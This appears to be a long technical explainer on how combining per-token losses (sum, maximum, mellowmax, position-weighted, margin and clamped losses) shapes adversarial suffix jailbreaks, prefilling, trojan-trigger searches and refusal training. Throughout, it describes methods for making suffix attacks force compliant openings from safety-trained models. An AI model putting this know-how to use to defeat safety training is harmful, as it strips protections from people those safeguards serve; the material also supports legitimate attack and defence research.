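# How the way token losses are combined affects jailbreak attacks and refusal training

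## How the losses of single tokens become one number

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a small piece of text such as a word or part of one. Developers train it on existing text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts each token. Aggregation is the rule for combining these losses into a single loss for a whole response. Most people add the losses or average them. This is a sensible default, but it can give a good score to a response in which one decisive word is very unlikely. Researchers who attack models or train them to refuse harmful requests have therefore tried other rules.

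### Tokens, probabilities and losses

Tokens are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) stresses that the output at each step is this whole distribution, not a word. The next token is then chosen in a separate step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens.

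The probability of a whole string is a product: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The per-token loss at position t is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the desired token there:

ℓ_t = −log p_t

A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the token losses of a string add up to minus the logarithm of the whole string's probability. Aboulalaâ derives the standard training loss in this way, as a sum over the tokens of each text, averaged over the texts. Minimising it means finding the model under which the training data are most probable.

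The loss at position t is computed with all the desired tokens before t already in place. A token can therefore have a tiny loss and still almost never appear, because the model rarely writes all the desired tokens before it.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, so the training program repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has already had its main training, using a smaller set of examples that the developer has picked for a purpose.

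### Refusal and the suffix attack

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests, for example, and their refusals tend to begin in much the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

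A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People first wrote jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with what is now the standard suffix attack. The attack searches for text that, when added to a request, makes the model begin its answer with a chosen string. This string is an affirmative opening that restates the request, used in the hope that a model that starts to comply will continue.

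Zou and colleagues target only the opening of a harmful answer because, they argue, a complete answer would fix one wording where many would do and would fit only one request. They also decided against targeting the first token alone, because a suffix can make an agreeable first word likely by changing the subject, so that the model answers some other question. The target is therefore a phrase of several tokens. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the phrase's probability, which is the plain sum of the token losses.

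In 2023 this attack produced harmful behaviour in Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on 99 of 100 test requests. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) still uses the same loss, the unweighted sum. In its tests on two sets of 50 requests, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack) was 44% and 54% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 28% on both sets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both models are old, so these rates may not carry over to current ones.

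### Four rules

A response of n tokens has n losses, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Four rules for combining them into one number cover most of what follows. Each rule also determines the weight of each token's gradient in the gradient of the combined loss, and this weight is what ultimately matters in training.

| Rule | Value | Weight on the gradient of token t |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ | 1 for every token |
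| Average | the sum divided by n | 1/n for every token |
| Maximum | the largest of the losses | 1 for the worst token, 0 for the others |
| Position-weighted sum | w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ | w_t, which the designer sets for each position |

For a target of fixed length, the sum and the average of the token losses differ only by a constant factor, so whatever raises one raises the other. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (2023) makes this point about training objectives. When responses differ in length, the two rules are no longer equivalent, because averaging gives each token in a long response less weight than a token in a short one. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists both "mean" and "sum" as ways to combine losses, with the mean as the default.

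Unlike the other rules, the maximum uses the loss of only one token. Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, survey such rules for the related problem of combining losses over training examples. They criticise the average for treating all losses alike even when some matter more, and the maximum for letting a single bad example dominate the training. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, had proposed a compromise, the average of the k largest losses, which is the maximum when k is 1 and the ordinary average when k is n, the total number of losses. For tokens, the counterpart of a bad example would be a word in the target that the model would never choose. A search that minimises the maximum may work only on lowering the loss of that word.

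Mellowmax, an operator from reinforcement learning, is a smoother compromise that lies between the average and the maximum. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) uses another, weighting each token's loss by a softmax of the losses so that tokens with large losses count for more. In its examples, the heavy weights fell mostly on words that set the format of the answer and less on words tied to the particular question. The weights depend on the size of a loss, not on where it occurs in the response.

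In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write jailbreak suffixes against another. They weighted the loss on the token at position t of the target response by 1/t, so the second token counts half as much as the first. Their reason was that the first affirmative tokens strongly influence everything the model writes after them.

The plain sum weights every token's loss equally, but gradient descent still raises the scores of unlikely tokens more. The derivative of −log p with respect to the score of the desired token is −(1 − p), so gradient descent raises that score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.89 for a token at 11%.

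### Three candidates

Suppose an attacker wants a model to begin with a certain four-token phrase and has found three suffixes, A, B and C. Each leaves the four tokens with different losses. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of tokens 1 to 4 | 2.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.2 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
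| Average | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Maximum | 2.2 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| Sum with weights 1/t | 2.31 | 1.35 | 0.73 |
| Chance of sampling the whole phrase | 8.2% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Probability of the first token | 11% | 52% | 90% |

Between A and B, an attacker who minimises the sum keeps A, whose sum is 2.5 against 2.6 for B. An attacker who minimises the maximum keeps B, whose maximum is much lower. The compromise of Fan and colleagues also selects B here for every k below 4.

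Which attacker is right depends on how the model generates text. If the model samples from its full distribution, the sum is the correct measure of the chance of getting the whole phrase, and A is slightly better. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is certain to produce B's phrase, because each of its tokens has a probability of 52% and no other token can have more. A's first token has a probability of only 11%, so greedy decoding picks a different token if any has a higher probability, as the first token of a stock refusal very probably does.

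A token with a loss below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, has a probability above one half. If the maximum loss is below 0.69, greedy decoding will therefore produce the whole string. An average loss below 0.69 doesn't guarantee this, as A's average of 0.625 shows.

The same thing happens with real text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, tested whether the open model Pythia 12B could reproduce passages from its training data. In one 50-token passage, every token was the model's top choice except the 37th, which was its second choice. Greedy decoding chose a different token at that point and departed from the passage, although the passage as a whole was more probable than the text greedy decoding produced. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step produced the complete passage with a probability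 of 16.2%, or about one try in six.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that people rarely use greedy decoding with language models in practice. This makes B's guarantee less useful against a deployed system that samples. But C gives another reason to consider more than the sum, one that does not depend on greedy decoding.

C has A's losses in reverse order. The sum, the average and the maximum are therefore the same for A and C, as is the result of any other rule that ignores the losses' positions, including mellowmax and the softmax weighting above. Hu and colleagues list this insensitivity to order among the properties that good aggregation rules tend to have. That seems right for training examples, whose order is arbitrary, but the order of words in a sentence is not. With weights of 1/t, C is best at 0.73, followed by B,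 with A far behind.

The difference between A and C matters if the first words decide whether the model refuses or complies, and there is good evidence that in many models they largely do. The attacker needs the model to start complying, not to write the exact phrase. Under suffix C, a sampling model writes the desired first word 90% of the time and all of the first three words 74% of the time. Under suffix A, it writes a different first word 89% of the time, so the low losses of 0.1 at the later positions apply to a sentence that it usually doesn't start.

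*AmpleGCG* (2024) examined jailbreak suffixes that failed despite reaching a low loss. The target tokens ranked near the top of the model's predictions at every position except the first, where the desired token ranked far down, and the models opened with a refusal. The overall loss was low because most of the tokens were easy to predict once the first one was in place.

Under the plain sum, about three quarters of the total push on the desired tokens' scores in suffix A goes to the first token. But a suffix search also chooses between whole suffixes by comparing their aggregated losses. Suppose a change to suffix A would lower the first loss from 2.2 to 1.2 and raise the other three from 0.1 to 0.5. The first token's probability would rise from 11% to 30%, but the sum would also rise, from 2.5 to 2.7, so a search that minimises the sum would reject the change. Under the maximum or the 1/t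 weights, the loss would fall.

The 1/t weighting is only a guess about how quickly the importance of a token falls with its position. A weighting that falls steeply enough is effectively the single-token target that Zou and colleagues avoided. In C, the badly predicted token is the last one, which 1/t weights least. If that token names the subject of the request, the model may agree readily and then talk about something else.

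### Producing a string and blocking one

The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can never exceed the probability of its least likely token. Someone who wants the model to produce the string therefore needs every token to be likely. For a phrase to appear half of the time, each token needs a probability of at least one half, and in practice much more. For example, twenty tokens at 90% each give the whole phrase a chance of only 12%.

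The same fact makes the string easy to stop, because one unlikely token is enough. Qi and colleagues give the limiting case, in which the first token of a harmful response has probability 0 and every later token has probability 1. The whole response then has probability 0, so the model looks safe, but it would always complete the response if the first token were supplied.

A user who can write the start of the model's answer can easily get the model past the first tokens. This is called prefilling. The three candidates can also represent the losses that a defender has achieved on a four-token harmful phrase. Before any prefilling, the whole phrase has a probability of about 8% for A and C and 7.4% for B. Once the first token is given, the chance that the model completes the phrase is 74% for A, 14% for B and 9% for C. A and C have the same total loss, but after one forced token the model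 is about eight times as likely to complete the phrase in A, because almost all of A's loss was on the first token.

A defender who looks only at the probability of the whole response cannot detect this, and has some reason to end up at A. Lowering the probability of an opening word blocks every response that begins with it, while blocking at the tenth word means dealing with all the beginnings that could lead there. Blocking early is much easier and, as long as nobody interferes with the opening, just as effective.

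The stricter aim that Qi and colleagues set out is to keep the rest of a harmful response improbable after any number of its tokens, or at least after the first k for some fairly large k. This means that the summed loss over the remaining tokens must be large from each of those starting points. Refusal depth is how far into a response safety training has changed what the model would write next. Position weights might increase it, but they can only act on positions that are in the data. If every refusal in the training set starts at the first word, the set contains no example of a harmful answer already under way, so all four rules give zero weight to what the model should do in that situation.

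## The mellowmax operator, from reinforcement learning to a 2023 trojan-finding contest

*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2017) introduced mellowmax to fix a fault in how some reinforcement learning programs estimate the value of their choices. The paper did not deal with language models. Mellowmax is useful for combining token losses because it ranks candidate B above candidate A, as the maximum does, but every token's loss still affects the result.

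### Softmax operators in value iteration

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn which actions bring the most reward. One standard method, value iteration, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a. The number estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. Each round recomputes the whole table from the previous one:

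new Q(s, a) = immediate reward + γ × M(action values in the next state)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, and M is an operator that turns a list of action values into one number. M is normally the maximum, on the assumption that the program will take the best action available. If the next state is random, the method averages over the possibilities. The rounds repeat until the table stops changing, which means it has reached a fixed point.

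Used for M, a softmax operator returns a value between the maximum and the average. It differs from the softmax function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, which returns a list of numbers rather than one. Asadi and Littman object to the maximum because it ignores every action but the best, which is a drawback for a program that still has to explore, and because it has no derivative where the best action changes. The average has neither problem, but it can't be made to approach the maximum.

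The usual compromise is the Boltzmann softmax, a weighted average in which larger values get larger weights:

boltz_β(x) = (x₁·exp(βx₁) + … + xₙ·exp(βxₙ)) / (exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ))

This is nearly the ordinary average when β is near 0 and nearly the maximum when β is very large. It is flawed because it is not a non-expansion, meaning an operator whose output never moves by more than the largest movement among its inputs. Suppose two copies of the table start from different guesses and differ by at most 1. If M is a non-expansion, they differ by at most γ after one round, γ² after two, and so on toward zero, so every starting guess leads to the same fixed point. Without this property, there could be two fixed points, or the method might never reach one.

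The Boltzmann softmax breaks the rule even in a small example. With β = 1 and two actions worth 0 and 2, it gives 1.76. If the better action's value rises by 1, to 3, the result rises by 1.10, to 2.86, because that action gains weight as well as value. A discount of 0.98 is not enough to correct this, since 0.98 × 1.10 is still more than 1. If the worse action then improves from 0 to 1, the result falls from 2.86 to 2.76, because the worse action takes weight away from the better one.

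Mellowmax takes the exponential of each value, averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm:

mm_ω(x) = (1/ω) · log( (exp(ωx₁) + … + exp(ωxₙ)) / n )

Adding the same amount to every input raises the output by that amount, and raising one input never lowers the output. These two properties make mellowmax a non-expansion, meaning that if no input changes by more than d, neither does the output. The output changes most when every input moves by d in the same direction, and then it changes by exactly d. In the example, with ω = 1, mellowmax rises from 1.43 to 2.36 when the better action gains 1, and then to 2.43 when the worse action improves.

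Asadi and Littman built a problem with two states and two actions in which the Boltzmann softmax has two fixed points. A learning program that used it never converged, because random variation kept moving its estimates from one fixed point towards the other. Mellowmax had a single fixed point, and the estimates converged to it quickly. On 200 randomly generated problems, the difference was smaller. Value iteration with the Boltzmann softmax failed to stop within 1,000 rounds on 8 of them and had more than one fixed point on 3. Neither happened with mellowmax, which took 201 rounds on average, compared with 232 for the Boltzmann softmax.

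So the fault is real but uncommon, and later work found that it may not matter much in practice. In *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, Song, Parr and Carin (2019) tested the operators in deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table. On six Atari games, the Boltzmann softmax and mellowmax both beat the maximum every time, but neither consistently beat the other. In Seaquest, the average scores were 4,090 for the maximum, 8,067 for the Boltzmann softmax and 6,476 for mellowmax. In Asterix, they were 197, 8,868 and 11,204.

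Their main explanation is that a network's value estimates are noisy, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. An operator that mixes in the other values lowers the result and makes the gradients less erratic. Song and colleagues also prove that with the Boltzmann softmax the values stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones, even when they never converge. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) adds that the Boltzmann softmax does converge to the optimal values if its parameter changes suitably during learning. Being a non-expansion is therefore sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary.

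### Mellowmax as a loss over tokens

To use mellowmax on a response, put the token losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ in place of the action values. As ω approaches 0 the result approaches the average loss, and as ω grows it approaches the maximum. Negative values of ω give a soft minimum, which approaches the smallest loss. (Some reinforcement learning for language models applies a soft minimum to the rewards of the steps in a response.)

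Since ℓ_t = −log p_t, the exponential of a token's loss is 1/p_t, the average number of draws needed to sample that token. At ω = 1, mellowmax is the logarithm of the average of these numbers. For candidate A, the numbers are 9.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, which average 3.1. For candidate B, they are all 1.9.

At ω = 1, mellowmax is the logarithm of the average of 1/p_t, which equals minus the logarithm of the harmonic mean of the token probabilities. The average loss is minus the logarithm of their geometric mean, the n-th root of their product. A single small probability lowers the harmonic mean much more than the geometric mean. For A, the geometric mean is 54% and the harmonic mean is 32%, while for B both are 52%.

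| ω | What mellowmax equals | A | B | Share of A's gradient on its first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | minus the log of the arithmetic mean probability | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4% |
| near 0 | the average loss | 0.625 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 1 | minus the log of the harmonic mean probability | 1.13 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 5 | a value close to the maximum loss | 1.92 | 0.65 | over 99% |
| very large | the maximum loss | 2.2 | 0.65 | 100% |

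The last column comes from the derivative. The gradient of mellowmax is a weighted average of the gradients of the token losses, and the weights are a softmax of the losses themselves:

weight of token t = exp(ωℓ_t) / (exp(ωℓ₁) + … + exp(ωℓₙ))

At ω = 1, a token's weight is proportional to 1/p_t, so a token with a probability of 1% gets 90 times the weight of a token at 90%. In A, the first token gets 73% of the gradient and each of the others gets about 9%. B is the better candidate for any ω above about 0.06, so even a slight departure from the plain average reverses their ranking.

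Mellowmax also changes which steps a search accepts. A search that minimizes the sum rejects the change to suffix A that makes the first token more likely and the other three less likely. The same change lowers mellowmax at ω = 1 from 1.13 to 0.73, so a search that minimizes mellowmax would accept it.

For positive ω, mellowmax is convex, so its value halfway between two sets of losses is never higher than the average of its values at the two ends. It also doesn't depend on the order of the losses. Together, these properties mean that among all sets of losses with the same sum, mellowmax is lowest when the losses are equal. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, apply the same formula to the losses of training examples and show that it equals the average loss plus a penalty for unevenness. The penalty is 1/ω times the KL divergence (a measure of how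 far one probability distribution is from another) between equal weights and the softmax weights. For A at ω = 1, the average is 0.625 and the penalty is 0.50. For B, the penalty is zero.

### Which properties carry over

Mellowmax remains smooth when it combines token losses instead of action values. The gradient of the maximum jumps from one token to another when a different token's loss becomes the largest, whereas mellowmax shifts the weight gradually. Li and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about the individual losses, that the combined loss is smooth for every finite ω. Its curvature can grow in proportion to ω when ω is large, so as mellowmax approaches the maximum, its gradient can change almost as abruptly.

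The combined loss is a convex function of the token losses, but this does not guarantee that training or suffix search will find the best solution. The token losses are not convex functions of a network's parameters, and a suffix is made of discrete tokens.

The non-expansion guarantee is of no use here. If no token loss changes by more than d, mellowmax still doesn't either, but this mattered in value iteration because each round's output became the next round's input. The model computes token losses afresh for each candidate suffix or training step, so there are no errors for the operator to amplify from round to round.

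But one of the two facts behind the guarantee does matter for losses. Raising an input to mellowmax never lowers the output, whereas with the Boltzmann softmax it can. With β = 1, the Boltzmann softmax gives A a combined loss of 1.64. If the losses of the three well-predicted tokens rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the combined loss falls to 1.61, even though no token has improved. Minimising it would therefore slightly favour making those tokens worse. Mellowmax rises in this case, from 1.13 to 1.18. Treating the Boltzmann weights as constants when taking the gradient removes the problem, because the result is exactly the gradient of mellowmax.

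The focus on the worst token carries over too, but it weakens as the target gets longer. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound showing that mellowmax over n tokens can fall below the maximum by as much as log(n)/ω. At ω = 1, that is 1.4 for four tokens and 3.0 for twenty. Suppose a twenty-token target has one token with a loss of 2.2 and nineteen with a loss of 0.1. Its mellowmax at ω = 1 is 0.41, which is better than the 0.65 of a target whose tokens all have a loss of 0.65. Yet greedy decoding is certain to produce the even target and will very likely fail to produce the uneven one. At ω = 2, the uneven target scores 0.83 and correctly ranks as the worse of the two.

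In reinforcement learning, *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (2020) similarly warns that with a badly chosen ω, mellowmax can give values much smaller than the maximum when there are many actions or when rewards are rare. A value of ω that suits a short phrase may be too small for a long one.

### The contest

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, usually by fine-tuning it to produce a fixed output whenever the input is a certain secret phrase, called the trigger. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes a contest that the machine-learning conference hosted that year, with one track on finding triggers and another on getting safety-trained models to misbehave.

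*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the trojan track. The organisers took Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the full model, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Half of the score measured how well an entrant's phrases made the model produce the target strings. The other half, called recall, measured how closely those phrases resembled the planted triggers.

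The organisers generated the outputs by greedy decoding, which is the situation in which candidate B beats candidate A.

The Confirm Labs team came first with the smaller trojan model, second with the larger one, and fourth in the part of the misbehaviour track that used the smaller model. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) explains how the team changed the loss of the standard suffix attack. The usual sum of token losses gives no priority to the positions where the model can go "off the rails", which matter most under greedy decoding. One could therefore work only on the target's least likely token, which means minimising the maximum token loss. The team used mellowmax as a softer alternative to the maximum.

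The formula in the team's account has a sign error. It takes the maximum, and then mellowmax, of the tokens' log-probabilities, but the largest log-probability belongs to the most likely token. With ω = 1, maximising the formula as printed would raise the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. That mean is 71% for A and 52% for B, so the search would keep A, where only 4% of the gradient falls on the one token that needs to become more likely. The surrounding explanation leaves little doubt that the team meant to minimise the mellowmax of the losses, which is equivalent to maximising a soft minimum of the log-probabilities.

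Straznickas and colleagues write that the new loss "dramatically increased" the performance of their search, and their phrases eventually produced every target string. In the comparison by Maloyan and colleagues, the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 on this half of the contest, and the unmodified standard attack scored 0.068. Mellowmax doesn't account for all of that gap, because the team had also tuned the search in other ways, which cut the average time per string from 120 seconds to 17. Most entrants also came close to a perfect score on producing the strings, some with simple trial-and-error methods that used no gradients.

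After the contest, the team ran a better test in response to a request for data. They ran the standard attack with the ordinary loss and again with mellowmax, on the 80 target strings from 4 starting points each, for at most 50 steps per run. The share of successful runs rose from under one eighth (fewer than 40 of 320) with the ordinary loss to over one fifth (more than 64 of 320) with mellowmax, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. Because the step limit was so low, the test mostly measures speed and doesn't show whether the ordinary loss would have caught up later.

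The team doubted the result for two reasons. The organisers had trained the contest models to resist attacks that use the ordinary loss, so any different loss might have done better. The limit on steps may also have made the task just hard enough for a modest improvement to look large. In response to the first doubt, the team recalled clear gains in the misbehaviour track, where the models were safety-trained versions of Llama 2 that had not gone through quite the same training, but they gave no figures. This one small test, on 2023 models trained to resist the ordinary loss, suggests only that mellowmax probably speeds up the search for a phrase that forces an exact string under greedy decoding.

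Forcing the target string was often not enough in the misbehaviour track. The Llama 2 models would begin with the forced agreeable words, then output a claim to be joking and decline. In other cases a model began the task and broke off mid-sentence to refuse. Straznickas and colleagues write that they were surprised by how often this happened. No rule for combining the losses of the target tokens could have directly prevented these refusals, because they come after the last token the loss covers. They also show that refusal in Llama 2 was not wholly confined to the first words of an answer.

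In the trojan track, no team found the planted triggers. The best recall was about 17%, and sentences picked at random from similar text scored between 14% and 17% because they shared some words with the triggers. The attack loss measures how strongly a phrase brings about the target string, and a great many phrases do so, mostly as unintended side effects of fine-tuning. Maloyan and colleagues report that none of the various losses they tried singled out the planted phrases. Straznickas and colleagues started searches from triggers they already knew. In the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at the known trigger in only about a third of cases. In the rest, it moved to unplanted phrases that made the target string more likely than the real trigger did.

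## Tests of other loss functions in suffix attacks

Recent suffix attacks, such as the one in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), still minimise the plain sum of token losses. Two groups argued in 2024 that this loss misleads the search, because a suffix can reach a low total and still leave the target's first word very unlikely. Researchers have since tried several other losses, and most report gains for their own version. The first controlled comparison, published in June 2026, found no consistent gain from two of these alternatives and found that changing the wording of the target helped much more.

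### Low losses and failed attacks

In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun ran a suffix search against Llama-2-7B-Chat for one randomly chosen request, recorded the loss of every candidate suffix, and checked which ones worked. Suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, but some with a low loss failed and many with a higher loss succeeded. The low-loss suffixes that failed had a high loss on the first token.

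The ordinary attack keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss. On 30 requests, that suffix worked against Llama 2 in 20% of cases. When Liao and Sun instead tried every candidate from the search, at least one worked for 77% of the requests. The comparison is uneven because the ordinary attack tries one suffix per request, while the alternative tries a huge number. Even a fairly good measure would miss some successes if it could pick only one suffix. The result shows that the lowest-loss suffix is often a poor choice, but it doesn't show that the loss is uninformative.

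Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, reached the same diagnosis with less direct evidence. They sampled suffixes at intervals during a search and measured the success rate of each. The most successful suffix overall did not have the lowest loss, and neither did the most successful one in the final batch. They attributed this to "token shift", their name for a high loss on the first tokens despite a low average loss. But they did not show losses for individual tokens, and other faults, such as a target phrase that tends to lead into a useless answer, would produce the same pattern.

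Their remedy is to give early tokens more weight. For a target of H tokens, the weight on token i is

w_i = 0.5 + 0.5 · cos(πi / 2H)

The weight falls from nearly 1 at the start to 0.5 at the last token, a much gentler slope than the 1/t weights of Paulus and colleagues. For a four-token phrase, the weights are 0.96, 0.85, 0.69 and 0.50. These weights still change the order of the three invented candidates. A has a loss of 2.2 on its first token and 0.1 on each of the other three, B has 0.65 on every token, and C has A's losses in reverse order. The weighted sums are 2.32 for A, 1.95 for B and 1.35 for C, so C ranks first and A last.

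The formula as printed in *Don't Say No* can't have this effect, because it multiplies each token's probability by the weight and then takes the logarithm of the product. Since log(w·p) = log w + log p, the weights only add a constant that is the same for every suffix, which changes neither the ranking nor the gradient. The weights have to multiply the logarithms to have an effect, and presumably they did in the experiments.

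With the new loss, the suffix with the lowest loss in the final batch was also the most successful. That loss also contains a term that penalises stock refusal phrases, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength of the refusal term, down to zero, in attacks on Llama 2 and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and report that their attack beat the ordinary one at every setting. With that term at zero, the weights are the only change, so this is some evidence that the weights help, at least against models of that generation.

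Weighting token losses by their size also gives the first token more weight when its loss is large. In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) tested a soft maximum, which weights the token losses by their softmax. Their attack succeeded 99.5% of the time against Llama 2, compared with 66% for the standard attack, but they had also changed the target phrases and added a term that suppresses wording typical of refusals. When they restored the plain average and kept the other changes, the search needed more tries to reach a high success rate, so the weighting did contribute.

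They ran a cleaner test, without the refusal term, on a different attack, in which the suffix makes a model repeat its hidden instructions. Replacing the plain average with the weighted loss raised the share of tokens recovered from 0.85 to 0.92 under greedy decoding and from 0.82 to 0.92 under sampling. The similarity of the whole strings rose less, from 0.77 to 0.81 and from 0.73 to 0.74. The goal in this attack is an exact string, as it was in the contest where mellowmax seemed to speed up the search.

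### Margin and clamped losses

Two other losses keep the sum but change what each token contributes to it. The margin loss works on the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At each position, the loss is the score of the strongest rival token minus the score of the target token, plus a chosen margin κ, or zero if the result is negative:

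margin term at t = max(0, κ + best rival's score − target's score)

With a margin of zero, a target token's term in the loss is zero when that token is the model's top choice. Ignoring ties, the whole loss is therefore zero exactly when greedy decoding would produce the target phrase.

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) took the margin loss from research on fooling image classifiers, where Carlini and Wagner introduced it in 2017. It was used there because the gradient of the ordinary loss can shrink as the desired output becomes likely. The gradient of the margin loss stays at full strength until the token has the required lead, and is zero after that.

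A clamped loss ignores tokens that are already likely enough. For a threshold c, the term is

clamped term at t = max(0, ℓ_t − c)

Thompson and Sklar, of the Confirm Labs team from the trojan contest, proposed such a loss in 2024. Ben-Tov and Sharif later tested it in *TROPT* (2026) with a threshold of 0.51, so a token drops out once its probability passes 60%.

The clamped loss lies between the sum and the maximum, depending on its threshold c. At c = 0 it is the plain sum. As c rises, tokens stop contributing to the gradient, starting with the best predicted, until only the worst-predicted token contributes, as under the maximum. The average of the k largest losses, which Fan and colleagues proposed for training examples, is similar, but it sets the number of losses that count instead of a minimum size.

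The margin loss covers a similar range. A very large margin keeps every token in the sum, while a margin of zero keeps only the target tokens that are less probable than a rival. If only one such token remains, it gets the whole gradient. The table applies both losses to the three candidates and assumes, for the margin loss, that a single rival has all the probability not assigned to the target token.

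| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Clamped at 60% | 1.69 | 0.56 | 1.69 |
| Margin of 0 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Margin of 5 | 15.3 | 19.6 | 15.3 |
| Margin of 5, first token counted five times | 43.7 | 39.3 | 26.3 |

B is better than A under the clamped loss and the margin of zero, as it is under the maximum. With a margin of 5, A is better, as under the plain sum. A lead of 5 in score makes the target token about 148 times as probable as its strongest rival. Even the tokens at 90% in this example fall well short of that, so none drops out of the loss.

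A large margin also spreads the push more evenly across the desired tokens than the plain sum does. Under the plain sum, A's first token gets 76% of the total push on the four desired tokens' scores. With a margin of 5, all four tokens get the same push, so the first token's share falls to 25%. Counting the first token's term five times raises its share to 63%, which is still less than under the plain sum.

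*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Çakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) used a margin loss with a margin of 5, averaged over the target's tokens. It reports obtaining results with both this loss and the ordinary one, which leaves open whether either is better.

Sitawarin and colleagues write that the margin loss worked better in their experiments. Their improved attack combined it with a changed target and various improvements to the search. The attack made Llama 2 produce the exact target string for 80% of requests, up from 56%. Changing the target alone raised the rate to 76%. The other changes added the remaining 4 points, though how much each change seems to contribute can depend on the order in which they are added. On two other open models, Vicuna-7B and OpenChat-3.5, where the change of target didn't apply, the other changes raised success by 10 points. Some of that may be due to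 the margin loss.

In the same paper, Sitawarin and colleagues used a much cruder rule to save queries when attacking a model through a paid interface. They compared each candidate's output with the target one token at a time and dropped the candidate at the first mismatch if another candidate matched further. A dropped candidate's loss counts as infinite. They reasoned that if the model doesn't write the first target token, the losses on later tokens don't matter.

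### The controlled comparison of June 2026

Ben-Tov and Sharif built *TROPT*, a software library that provides many suffix searches and losses through one interface, partly because earlier papers had tended to change several things at once. In one study they started from a standard attack with the ordinary loss and changed one element at a time. The target was Google's Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They tested eight variants, running each one three times on each of 15 harmful requests from different random starting points.

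They then added each of the 45 suffixes to 100 other requests and had a separate model score the answers. The average score measures how well a suffix works on requests that weren't used in the search. This is a harder goal than getting an answer to the original request, and a different one from forcing a particular phrase, so a loss could be very good at forcing that phrase without raising this score.

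The margin loss gave no consistent gain. Its median score was slightly below the standard attack's, even though Ben-Tov and Sharif counted the first token's term five times. The result is only weak evidence against the 2024 diagnosis, which implies that extra weight on the first token should help. They used a margin of 5, and as the worked example shows, that can leave a badly predicted first token with a smaller share of the effort than it gets under the plain sum. We can therefore infer little from this test about the effect of adding first-token weights to the ordinary loss.

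The clamped loss also scored below the standard attack when each search worked on a single request. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif ran searches on ten requests at once, the clamped loss reached about 1.5 times the standard attack's median.

The reversal has a plausible explanation. With one request, clamping stops improving a token once it reaches 60%, and a token that barely reaches 60% on that request may fall short on others. With ten requests, the loss combines the tokens of ten targets, and an ordinary search can keep lowering it by improving the requests that already work. Clamping removes that option, so the search works on the requests that still fail.

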